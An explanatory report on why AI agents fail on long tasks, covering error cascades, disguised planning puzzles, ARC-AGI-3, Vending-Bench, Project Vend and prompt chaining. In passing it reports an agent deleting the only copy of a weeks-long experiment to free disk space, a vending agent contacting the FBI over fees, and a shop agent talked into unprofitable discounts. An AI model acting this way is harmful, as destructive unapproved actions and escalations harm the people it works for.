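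Thinking before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct result, may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the context. They also suggest that the model approached each new turn more independently because the setup removed the working from earlier turns.

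Telling models to check their earlier answers worked less well. It helped Google's Gemma models at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped more. That is easy with a running total, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. An agent that has to follow an instruction from turn 2 can't discard the early turns so freely.

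The researchers also tested how many words the models could add up in a single turn. Without written working, no model they tried managed more than six. With written working, the longest lists that the models added correctly at least 80% of the time were 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the simple model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Little of this carries over directly to office work, where an agent would use a calculator and face less obvious choices. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

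They also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs. About 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, resembled it, as did 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. These are loose estimates, since the researchers looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent may also do that because it can't find a better approach.

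Hamilton's finding that the failure rate falls and Sinha and colleagues' finding that models get worse with every turn can both be true, because they measured different things. Hamilton compared success across tasks of different lengths, where a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall. Sinha and colleagues followed the same task from turn to turn, and the decline from self-conditioning appeared in models that answered without thinking.

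### Where real runs go wrong

Unlike a running total, most agent tasks don't have one right answer at every turn. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents based on Claude, GPT, Gemini and several Chinese models. The agents repaired software, carried out tasks in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, judging each step by what the agent could have known at the time. The researchers also had a label for every step of the software and terminal tasks.

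They then used other language models to sort 6,967 mistakes into root faults, which are new errors, and cascades, which follow from an earlier error. Suppose an agent assumes a company keeps all its customers in one database table, when business customers are in a second one. That assumption is a root fault. If the agent then asks for a column that exists only in the second table, gets an error message and tries the same request twice more, those failed requests are cascades.

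Counting mistakes without this distinction gives a misleading picture. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only 35% of them were root faults. Among reasoning mistakes, 69% were. In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the very first mistake was one of reasoning or planning. Making an agent better at typing valid commands would therefore remove many visible errors and leave many of their causes in place. (The two judging models agreed only moderately well on which faults were roots, so these shares are approximate.)

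The step labels also show that errors cluster. In the software tasks, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In the terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A step was thus 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after an error as after a correct step. This is consistent with self-conditioning but doesn't prove it, because a wrong belief about the database or a hard stretch of the task could also cause several errors without any influence from the transcript.

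Errors cluster, so steps are not independent as the simple model assumes. At the rates for software tasks, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, a run of 28 steps, the average length for these tasks, would have a 25% chance of containing none. With the clustering that Rahman and colleagues measured, the chance is 43%, but the runs that do contain errors contain several each.

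Agents recovered from far fewer errors than the optimistic calculation assumed. After a first mistake, they solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. When they noticed a mistake, an error message had usually alerted them. Without one, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Good feedback seems to have mattered more than noticing mistakes. Agents repairing software overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because tests could later expose the problem and confirm the fix. Agents in the terminal usually noticed that something was wrong, yet solved only 19% of these tasks. Rahman and colleagues treat the findings on recovery and the comparison between fields as provisional because the samples were smaller.

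In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct when judged by itself. For example, an agent may write an accurate summary of a file that contains the wrong customers. A supervisor who reads only the final message would have no reason to doubt it.

An agent can also pass a test while causing damage that the test doesn't detect. One agent ran out of disk space during a programming task and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The benchmark still counted the task as solved. The simple model counts a mistake only if it stops the agent from finishing, so it leaves out damage like this, which mattered more than the completed task.

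To find such errors automatically, Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on the labelled runs. The best of six general-purpose models found the exact first mistake in only 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. In the main test of whether Scout could improve results, an agent attempted each task several times, and the researchers kept the attempt that Scout scored highest. This raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs (75.6% to 78.0%), and on the biological analyses (50.1% to 53.2%).

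The improvement on Terminal-Bench is large, but the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so it amounts to seven or eight more solved. The tasks also come from a field that supplied most of Scout's training data. Scout picked among finished attempts, which multiplies the cost and can't undo damage such as a deleted folder. Rahman and colleagues propose, as a next step, a checker that stops an agent right after its first mistake. This could do more, but it would still miss some failures, because about 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake and went wrong gradually.

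### How failures change as tasks get longer

Rahman and colleagues used existing tasks without changing their length, so their longer tasks may also have been harder in other ways. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) deliberately lengthened tasks in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a separate study from the one that introduced FLARE. Their benchmark, HORIZON, either adds necessary steps to a task, such as a permission check before changing a file, or joins several short tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs, mainly with GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms.

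Success held up fairly well over the first extensions and then dropped sharply. Agents on websites failed after only a few extensions, while those working with operating systems and databases lasted longer.

Success fell most steeply on the robot-arm tasks. The GPT-5 models succeeded in 92.6% of the shortest tasks, then in 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks grew longer. If the longer tasks had been a series of short ones, each with a 92.6% chance of success, it would have taken about 34 of them to bring success down to 7.4%. The real tasks were much shorter than that, so their parts must have interfered with one another. For example, a block placed early on may be in the way later. But in this test the model had to write the whole plan before the arms moved, with no chance to react. The test is therefore closer to single-prompt use than to an agent, and is weak evidence of how agents with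 feedback would do.

Planning errors, especially splitting a goal into the wrong parts or putting them in the wrong order, became more prominent in longer tasks. So did memory failures, in which the agent lost information or stopped following an earlier instruction. In one example, a database agent deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data. Each command is valid, but running them in this order causes a mistake that can't be repaired.

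Across tasks of all lengths, 72.5% of failures arose while the agent was carrying out the task. This category covers planning errors, misunderstood instructions, problems with the environment and the build-up of earlier mistakes. The other 27.5% came from memory problems and false assumptions, though memory problems mattered more in long tasks. Another language model assigned these categories. The researchers compared its labels with one human annotator's on 40 failed runs and found close agreement, closer than that between two human annotators. Forty runs is a fairly small sample for checking a method used to sort thousands.

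HORIZON and the study by Rahman and colleagues both find that early planning mistakes are important. Neither study shows that the newest models fail in the same proportions. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet date from 2025, and more capable models will reach the sharp drop later, if at all, on these tasks.

### Losing the goal in a long context

A large context window helps with only some of the memory failures. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of more than 1,500 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish three things that people often confuse. A long task needs many steps. A long context is a large amount of text that a model can read at once. Long-term memory keeps information available from one step or session to the next. A harness can carry a long task through a small window by summarising as it goes. Even with a huge window, a model may still start every session without any information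 from the last.

One way an agent can lose a fact is for it to drop out of the context, as happened to AutoGPT's record of finished work. In one of HORIZON's examples, an agent scrolls through a list of contributors to a software project until the first contributors' figures no longer fit in the context window, so it can't compare them with the rest. A larger window would prevent this.

In the other case, the agent still has the fact but fails to use it. For example, a shopping agent filters for new items only, browses for a long time, and then puts a refurbished item in the cart, although the instruction is still in its context. Wang and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the term usually means losing an older skill after training on new material.) A larger context window doesn't help here, and may do harm if it fills up with irrelevant text.

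*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which web agents succeeded in 40–50% of tasks when the history was short. With a longer history, they succeeded in fewer than 10% of the same tasks, although the necessary information was still in the context. The agents mostly lost track of the objective and repeated actions that got them nowhere. In another 2025 study, programming agents in long conversations reopened files they had already read, repeated commands that had already failed and wrote redundant summaries, which made the context even longer.

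Shortening the context can break this cycle. One proposed method, Context-Folding, lets an agent work on part of a task in a separate branch and then keep only a short summary of the result. This would also remove failed attempts that might encourage further errors. But a summary leaves out details, and the agent has to write it before knowing which ones will matter. For example, if the summary says only "Found three suitable laptops", the agent will no longer know which were new when it has to choose one.

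Instructions are easier to protect than observations because they are usually known at the start. Wang and colleagues recommend memory systems that bring early constraints back when the agent needs them. For the shopping agent, the harness could store "new items only" outside the conversation and reinsert it just before each purchase. Ordinary software could also compare the item's listed condition with the stored instruction and block the purchase if they differ, so the rule would no longer depend on the model's attention. This only works for constraints that someone has written down in advance.

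## What happens when the situation is unfamiliar or changes midway?

In most of the tests so far, the agent knew the rules or could read them in its instructions. Real work is often less orderly. A new employer may have its own names for familiar things, a system may be undocumented, or a supplier may miss a delivery halfway through a plan. An agent can cope with one of these kinds of novelty and fail badly at another.

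The failures have two common explanations. One is that models recall patterns from their training and do badly where no pattern fits. The other is that they lack what anyone would need in a new situation, such as facts about it, time to experiment and a record of what they have tried. A model that lacks these things should improve once it can explore and keep notes, but a model that depends on familiar patterns should have trouble even when it has all the facts.

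### A familiar puzzle in unfamiliar words

*PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, makes it possible to check the second prediction. Many of its puzzles come from Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle, here with a robot hand that moves one block at a time. A variant called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the puzzles and changes the words. Here is a small example, written both ways with the test's own vocabulary:

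| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is on A. A and B are on the table. B and C are clear. The hand is empty. | C craves A. Planet A, planet B. Province B, province C. Harmony. |
| Goal | A is on B. | A craves B. |
| One of the four rules | You can unstack X from Y if X is on Y, X is clear and the hand is empty. You are then holding X, and Y is clear. | You can feast X from Y if X craves Y, province X and harmony. Then pain X, and province Y. |
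| Solution | Unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B. | Feast C from A, succumb C, attack A, overcome A from B. |

Replacing "craves" with "is on" and "feast" with "unstack" turns the right-hand column into the left-hand one. The prompt states all the rules in both versions, so a model doesn't need to explore to find them. The names make no difference to a conventional planning program. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a planner called Fast Downward solved all 600 disguised puzzles, in about a quarter of a second each.

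GPT-4 depended almost completely on the names used in the puzzles. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), it solved 210 of 600 ordinary puzzles, but only one when misleading words replaced the names and none when random strings did. Other ways of writing the prompt helped a little, and *PlanBench* lists 26 correct answers out of 600 with misleading words and 12 with random strings.

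Reasoning models changed this. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the same 600 puzzles, which have 3 to 5 blocks and take 2 to 16 steps to solve.

| | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 35.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

o1-preview's success rate still fell by about half when the vocabulary changed, but with no more information than GPT-4, it solved hundreds of puzzles on which GPT-4 had scored close to zero. Unlike GPT-4, it had been trained to work through problems at length in writing, which evidently reduces the dependence on familiar words without removing it.

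A more recent experiment shows that the loss is gradual. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave the open model Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 puzzles five times, each time with more of the names replaced by meaningless ones. It solved 27 with the original names, 19 with half of them replaced and 16 with all of them replaced. It never declined to answer, but it produced more actions that were badly formed or broke the rules. Forty puzzles is a small sample, and Qwen 2.5-72B dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how the leading models of 2026 would do.

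Models may lose some points on disguised puzzles for reasons other than reciting from memory. Random strings are harder to copy correctly, and a person would also make more slips with "province" and "harmony" than with "clear" and "empty". But some errors do look like recall. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a language model trained specifically on planning problems, none of them disguised. It scored zero on the disguised puzzles and tended to answer with actions from ordinary Blocksworld, although the prompt didn't mention them.

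Wu and colleagues found something similar in 2023 with what they called counterfactual tasks. They took tasks that GPT-4 did well and changed one assumption, for example by asking for sums in base 9 instead of base 10. In base 9, 25 + 37 is 63 rather than 62, because 5 + 7 makes one nine with three left over. Only the rule for when to carry changes, yet GPT-4 did much worse on the unusual versions. It still did better than chance on many of them, so Wu and colleagues concluded that it had some general ability but also relied heavily on the usual case.

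*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* suggests a neat way to separate a lack of understanding from a difficulty with words: give the model a dictionary that translates the disguised names back. A model that can solve ordinary Blocksworld and can also look up words should then lose most of the gap. For an office agent the practical version is a glossary of the company's jargon in the prompt. (Smaller changes of wording can affect results too, which is a matter for prompt engineering.)

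### Games without instructions

Mystery Blocksworld states all its rules, though under odd names, while ARC-AGI-3 leaves the player to work them out. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to measure how well AI systems pick up new skills. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at most five keys, an undo key and the option of clicking on a square, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is an easy, wordless tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

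For the human baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports tests with 486 members of the public, who typically spent seven or eight minutes on a game. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. The often-repeated claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game the first time they saw it, not that a typical person would solve them all.

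The score depends on how many actions the player needs, since someone who understands a game needs fewer than someone who tries everything. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, the agent gets

(h/a)²

for that level, with a cap on the extra credit for beating the baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count. The foundation stops a run at five times the baseline, and later levels weigh more. In a game with five levels, the tutorial level contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last level a third.

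When the foundation released the games in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. An agent could get 0.50% by finishing only the tutorial level of every game, even if it took nearly four times as many actions as the human baseline. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next models also scored below 0.50%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%.

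Six months after the launch, however, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. In the second setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote its notes in its own algebra-like notation. In a game with extendable bars, for example, it recorded a plan as a list of which bar to lengthen or shorten and by how much.

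Scores have risen further since then. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) covers the results of early December, in which Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard setup with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% when its reasoning was preserved.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called Astra impressive but wrote that nobody knew how robust the ability was. He expected plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize largely agrees about open-ended tasks. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Once an agent has worked out a game, it can rely on what it has learned, which is rarely possible in a market or an office.

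### What the early scores were measuring

Scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in half a year. They had been low partly because of how the standard setup handles memory. The model reasons about the current picture and replies with a move, but only the reply carries over to the next turn. A model may work out over thousands of tokens that a blue square opens a door, but unless it writes this in its reply, it has to work it out again.

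OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) showed the effect of two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other condensed the conversation when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both settings on.

This started an argument about fairness. As The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported, Chollet objects to software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that are "available to all API users". ARC Prize now publishes both scores. For Astra, it also varied how much the model reasoned before each move:

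| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns show the same model playing the same games, so a lack of familiar patterns can't explain the gap between them. Thinking longer about each move made little difference when Astra kept its reasoning, but helped a good deal when it didn't, probably because the model had to reconstruct what it had already known. On the games that both setups solved, keeping the reasoning also cut token use by 49%.

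But lost reasoning can't explain the whole rise. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the minimal official setup in the spring, and Astra scored 62.7% in September without the extra memory. The models had also improved, either because they had become better at figuring out rules in general or because they had trained on similar games. The foundation worries about the second possibility, and argues in its ARC-AGI-3 report that leading models had probably trained on many puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. It cites a Gemini model that used those tests' colour codes in its reasoning although the prompt had not given them. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and made them unlike the public ones, which makes it harder to prepare for them this way but doesn't rule it out.

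The picture format may also have made ARC-AGI-3 harder for models. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text-based discovery games, includes an experiment with five public ARC-AGI-3 games rewritten as short strings of characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, though it had scored 0.40% on the official test. The comparison is rough, because the public games are easier than the private ones and the rewriting lost some of the spatial logic. Still, the result suggests that the model could discover hidden rules despite its near-zero official score.

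The foundation disagrees that perception was the limit, and points to a harness from Duke University that let a model search its own history with code. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 received the same grids of numbers with and without the harness, but scored 97.1% with it and 0% without it. In another game, it scored 0% both times. The harness's designers had worked with only three public games, so the foundation treats the result as a warning that help tailored to some games may do nothing for others. The scores also fit the idea that models needed better access to what they had already seen, at least in games where the harness helped.

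Keeping notes can replace some of the lost memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open Chinese model that tests a guess about a game with a few moves at a time, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's 2026 competition, running on a single graphics card without internet access. Frieder built the system for this competition and credits its performance to many design choices together, so the score doesn't show how much the files alone contributed.

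### When more exploring doesn't help

If agents fail in new situations because they can't explore enough, giving them more time should help. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three invented worlds whose rules an agent had to discover and then describe. In the first, the agent moves around a grid to work out how five letters affect its score and energy. In the second, it submits pairs of letter sequences to infer the five rules that transform them. The third is an alien genetics laboratory, where the agent crosses organisms that have three copies of each gene and studies the offspring. The agents could take notes and run code.

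The rules for the letters are easy to misjudge. An agent that lands on a D gains one point if it has at least 10 units of energy. With less than that, it loses two points and regains 10 units. An agent that first lands on a D with high energy will see the letter as a reliable bonus. To discover the rest of the rule, it has to land on a D again with less than 10 units and notice that the result contradicts its notes.

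People did considerably better than the five models in the study, which were Gemini 2.5 Pro and four Chinese open models, all from 2024 or 2025. Extra steps made little difference. Luo and colleagues gave the Chinese model GLM-4.5 between 25 and 150 steps on the grid. Its average score peaked at 7.3 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. In the genetics laboratory, it did best with the lowest step limit. When the models could choose when to stop, some stopped very early. DeepSeek-V3 made about 12 tool calls in the laboratory instead of 71, and its score rose slightly.

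Luo and colleagues attribute many failures to "in-context locking", in which an agent settles on an early assumption or habit and keeps to it. They also measured how evenly GLM-4.5 spread its probabilities over possible next tokens, and found that its output became more predictable as a run went on. That is weak evidence by itself, because an agent that sends the same kinds of commands for an hour will become more predictable even if its reasoning is sound. Stronger evidence is that clearing the conversation when it neared the limit, and having the agent reread its own notes, worked better than adding steps. The notes kept the findings but left out the long record of old attempts.

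The argument that length is the main problem is less convincing. When the number of letters on the grid rose from one to five, GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4% to 5.6% of the available points. But each letter was worth 20 points, so the available total rose from 20 to 100. The agent earned 6.9 points with one letter and about 5.6 with two, three, four or five. It discovered roughly as much in every case, and the percentage fell mainly because there was more to discover. Even with a single letter and unlimited attempts, the agent usually failed, so length can't be the only problem.

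Luo and colleagues presented the study at the ICML conference in 2026, but it tested these older models. Current models would probably do far better, judging by Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where its notes on the games contained the kind of rule that UltraHorizon requires.

### When something breaks the plan

An agent that understands its situation can still fail when the situation changes. Running a vending machine is a good test of this because every part of the job is easy. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 to run a simulated machine. The agent has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a small daily fee. But a poor decision may not affect the cash balance until weeks later.

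Backlund and Petersson ran each model several times, and results varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run lost money. Every model had runs that went wrong, often over something small. In the best-known case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered because the expected delivery date had come. When it couldn't restock the machine, it declared that the business had failed and was closed. The simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, which the model treated as theft and tried to report to the FBI.

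The agent could have checked its stock and waited a day. It had the tools and plenty of time, so a lack of information doesn't explain this failure well. Nor did the breakdowns clearly coincide with the point at which the context window filled up. They look more like in-context locking. The agent treated a forecast as a fact and then interpreted each new event in a way that preserved the mistake. Once the transcript contained a failed business and a thief, a letter to the FBI was a natural continuation. (A tool that times out is a milder surprise, and how agents handle such faults is a question of reliability.)

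Later models have done much better. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, followed it with Vending-Bench 2, which *AutoVend* (2026) describes as a simulated year of business. Starting from $500 again, Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 three months later. A model that panicked over a late delivery would be unlikely to get that far. But the totals also reflect better prices and tougher negotiation, so they don't measure how well an agent recovers from a surprise. A direct test would run the same business with and without the late delivery and compare the outcomes.

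In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model, which went by the name Claudius, ordered the goods and set the prices, and people did the physical work. Most of the surprises came from customers. One employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others joined in, so Claudius stocked metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes. When someone pointed out that nearly all of its customers were employees who got a discount, it announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. It also turned down a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

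On 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that it had no body, it sent alarmed messages to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after it identified the date and wrongly explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. The shop lost money over the month.

Anthropic's explanation for the discounts is close to the idea of familiar patterns. The model had been trained as a helpful assistant, and such assistants tend to say yes, even when a shopkeeper should refuse. Claudius could have looked up the cost of a tungsten cube before quoting a price, but its usual role didn't make that the obvious next step.

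The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius also got better tools for tracking costs and customers, and a procedure that required it to check prices and delivery times, which it could have looked up all along, before making an offer. The shop expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. Anthropic considered the procedure one of the most useful changes, and more useful than appointing a second agent as chief executive.

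The agents still had trouble with requests that no procedure covered. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents responded enthusiastically until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures in the United States.

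## How well does a chain of prompts stand in for a plan?

Claudius did better with a procedure because people at Anthropic had already worked out what a shopkeeper should check before quoting a price. Chained prompting often works in a similar way. It splits a task into several model calls, each using the output of earlier ones, so that no single call has to handle everything. Either a programmer still has to choose and order the steps beforehand, or the model has to do it during the task, usually with examples to imitate.

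### Worked examples and smaller questions

Chain of thought became popular as a way of writing a single prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed a few problems with fully worked solutions before the new one. With only eight such examples, Google's PaLM model set a record on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. But the format leads the model through a single sequence of steps. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues that this is poorly suited to planning, because a planner often has to compare several paths or return to an earlier step.

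*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced least-to-most prompting, which uses separate calls to the model. To join the last letters of "paper, cloud, river, stone", the first call only splits the list into growing pieces: "paper, cloud", then "paper, cloud, river", then all four words. The second call joins the last letters of "paper, cloud" to get "rd". The next prompt includes that answer, so the model only has to add the "r" of "river". The last call adds the "e" of "stone" to make "rdre".

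The examples in the prompt had two or three words. On lists of four words, a version of GPT-3 got 94.0% right with least-to-most prompting and 84.2% with chain of thought. On lists of twelve, it got 74.0% and 31.8%, respectively. Most of the remaining errors were letters that the model dropped or doubled. A constant error rate of 2–3% for each added word would roughly produce the decline from 94.0% to 74.0%, so splitting the task made every step easy but did nothing to correct a step that went wrong.

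Somebody also had to know how to split the problem. Zhou and colleagues got their best result on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. Accuracy on long commands rose from 16.2% with chain of thought to 99.7%. The researchers had already put much of the solution in the prompts by writing eight examples of how to break up a command and fourteen of how to translate the pieces.

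In a fixed chain, people choose all the steps in advance. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) tested this approach with 20 employees of a large software company. One of the two tasks was to turn blunt criticism of someone's presentation into a friendly review with suggestions. The first call to the model listed the problems, such as too much text on the slides. Separate calls then suggested improvements for each problem, and a last call combined everything into a paragraph. Each participant also did the same task with the same model, Google's LaMDA, in an ordinary text box.

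Two raters who didn't know which method had produced which result preferred the chained one in 85% and 80% of comparisons. The chain also changed how people worked. With the text box, people made 51% of their reruns without changing anything, just hoping for a better result. With the chain, this fell to 36%, and people more often edited the model's output instead of deleting it.

These participants could correct a bad list of problems before the model wrote suggestions, so the study is weaker evidence about chains that run unattended. The researchers had also built the chains. When participants were free to change them at the end, 15 proposed at least one change and 11 got one to work. Wu and colleagues warn that splitting a task can make the result worse if its parts depend on one another. For example, if a speaker is losing the audience by talking too fast, separate calls for the two problems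 could suggest remedies that don't fit together.

### Thoughts, actions and observations

Least-to-most prompting and fixed chains both set the steps before any results come in. In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the model instead chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. It can also write "thoughts" between actions. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it stays in the context, where later outputs can build on it. The prompt contains one or more complete runs written by a person.

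In the run below, the agent has to put a spray bottle on the toilet in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The run follows an example from *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* by Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in simpler wording.

| Type | Model's output | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | I need to find a spray bottle, take it and put it on the toilet. | OK |
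| Thought | It is probably in a cabinet or on the countertop. I'll start with cabinet 1. | OK |
| Action | Go to cabinet 1 | A cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle |
| Action | Go to cabinet 2 | A spray bottle |
| Thought | I have found it. Next I need to take it. | OK |
| Action | Take the spray bottle | The agent is holding the spray bottle |
| Action | Go to the toilet | The toilet is in front of the agent |
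| Action | Put the spray bottle on the toilet | Task complete |

A single prompt could have produced the opening thoughts, but it could not have revealed that cabinet 1 had no spray bottle. The thoughts serve partly as a plan, since they list the subgoals in order and record which one comes next.

PaLM using ReAct completed 71% of the ALFWorld chores with the best of six prompts and 57% on average, so the choice of examples mattered even with ReAct. The best result without thoughts was 45%. In WebShop, the simulated online shop, adding thoughts raised success from 30.1% to 40.0%.

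The results were mixed on factual questions, for which the agent could search Wikipedia. ReAct did better than chain of thought at checking claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but slightly worse on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several articles (27.4% against 29.4%). Yao and colleagues read a sample of HotpotQA answers and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none with ReAct. But 47% of the ReAct failures were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, and another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. Switching between the two methods when one seemed stuck or unsure gave the best results.

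### Searching several paths

ReAct carries out each action before considering the next. If a task can be worked out before acting, the model can instead try several ways to start and drop the bad ones. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once.

Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one call proposes first calculations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Other calls rate whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, using "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The harness keeps the five best candidates and repeats the process with each. From 4, 4 and 10, the model can calculate 10 − 4 = 6 and then 4 × 6 = 24.

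| Method with GPT-4 | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one attempt | 4.0% |
| Chain of thought, most common of 100 answers | 9.0% |
| Chain of thought, at least one of 100 answers correct | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping one candidate | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping five candidates | 74% |

About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first calculation, because the three numbers left could no longer make 24. This resembles the result on knowledge graphs, where one early decision explained most of the difference between methods. Tree search helps because a bad first step doesn't end the attempt.

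It also takes far more calls to the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives an estimate of about 70 partial solutions per game, with four calls for each, or 280 calls. The researchers also had to decide what counts as a step. In the Game of 24 it was one calculation, in a crossword the word for one clue, and in a writing task a short plan for the whole text. The step had to be small enough for the model to suggest good candidates and large enough for it to judge how promising they were. Finding the right size for a new kind of task is part of the planning, and here the researchers did that part.

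### How much do the examples contribute?

If worked examples teach a model a method, the model should be able to use it on larger problems. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with very easy Blocksworld puzzles. All the blocks start on the table, and the goal is a single stack in a given order, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others one by one. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the 261 test puzzles had up to 20 blocks.

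| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that explain why each move is valid | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of a method for all Blocksworld puzzles | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples of building one stack | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

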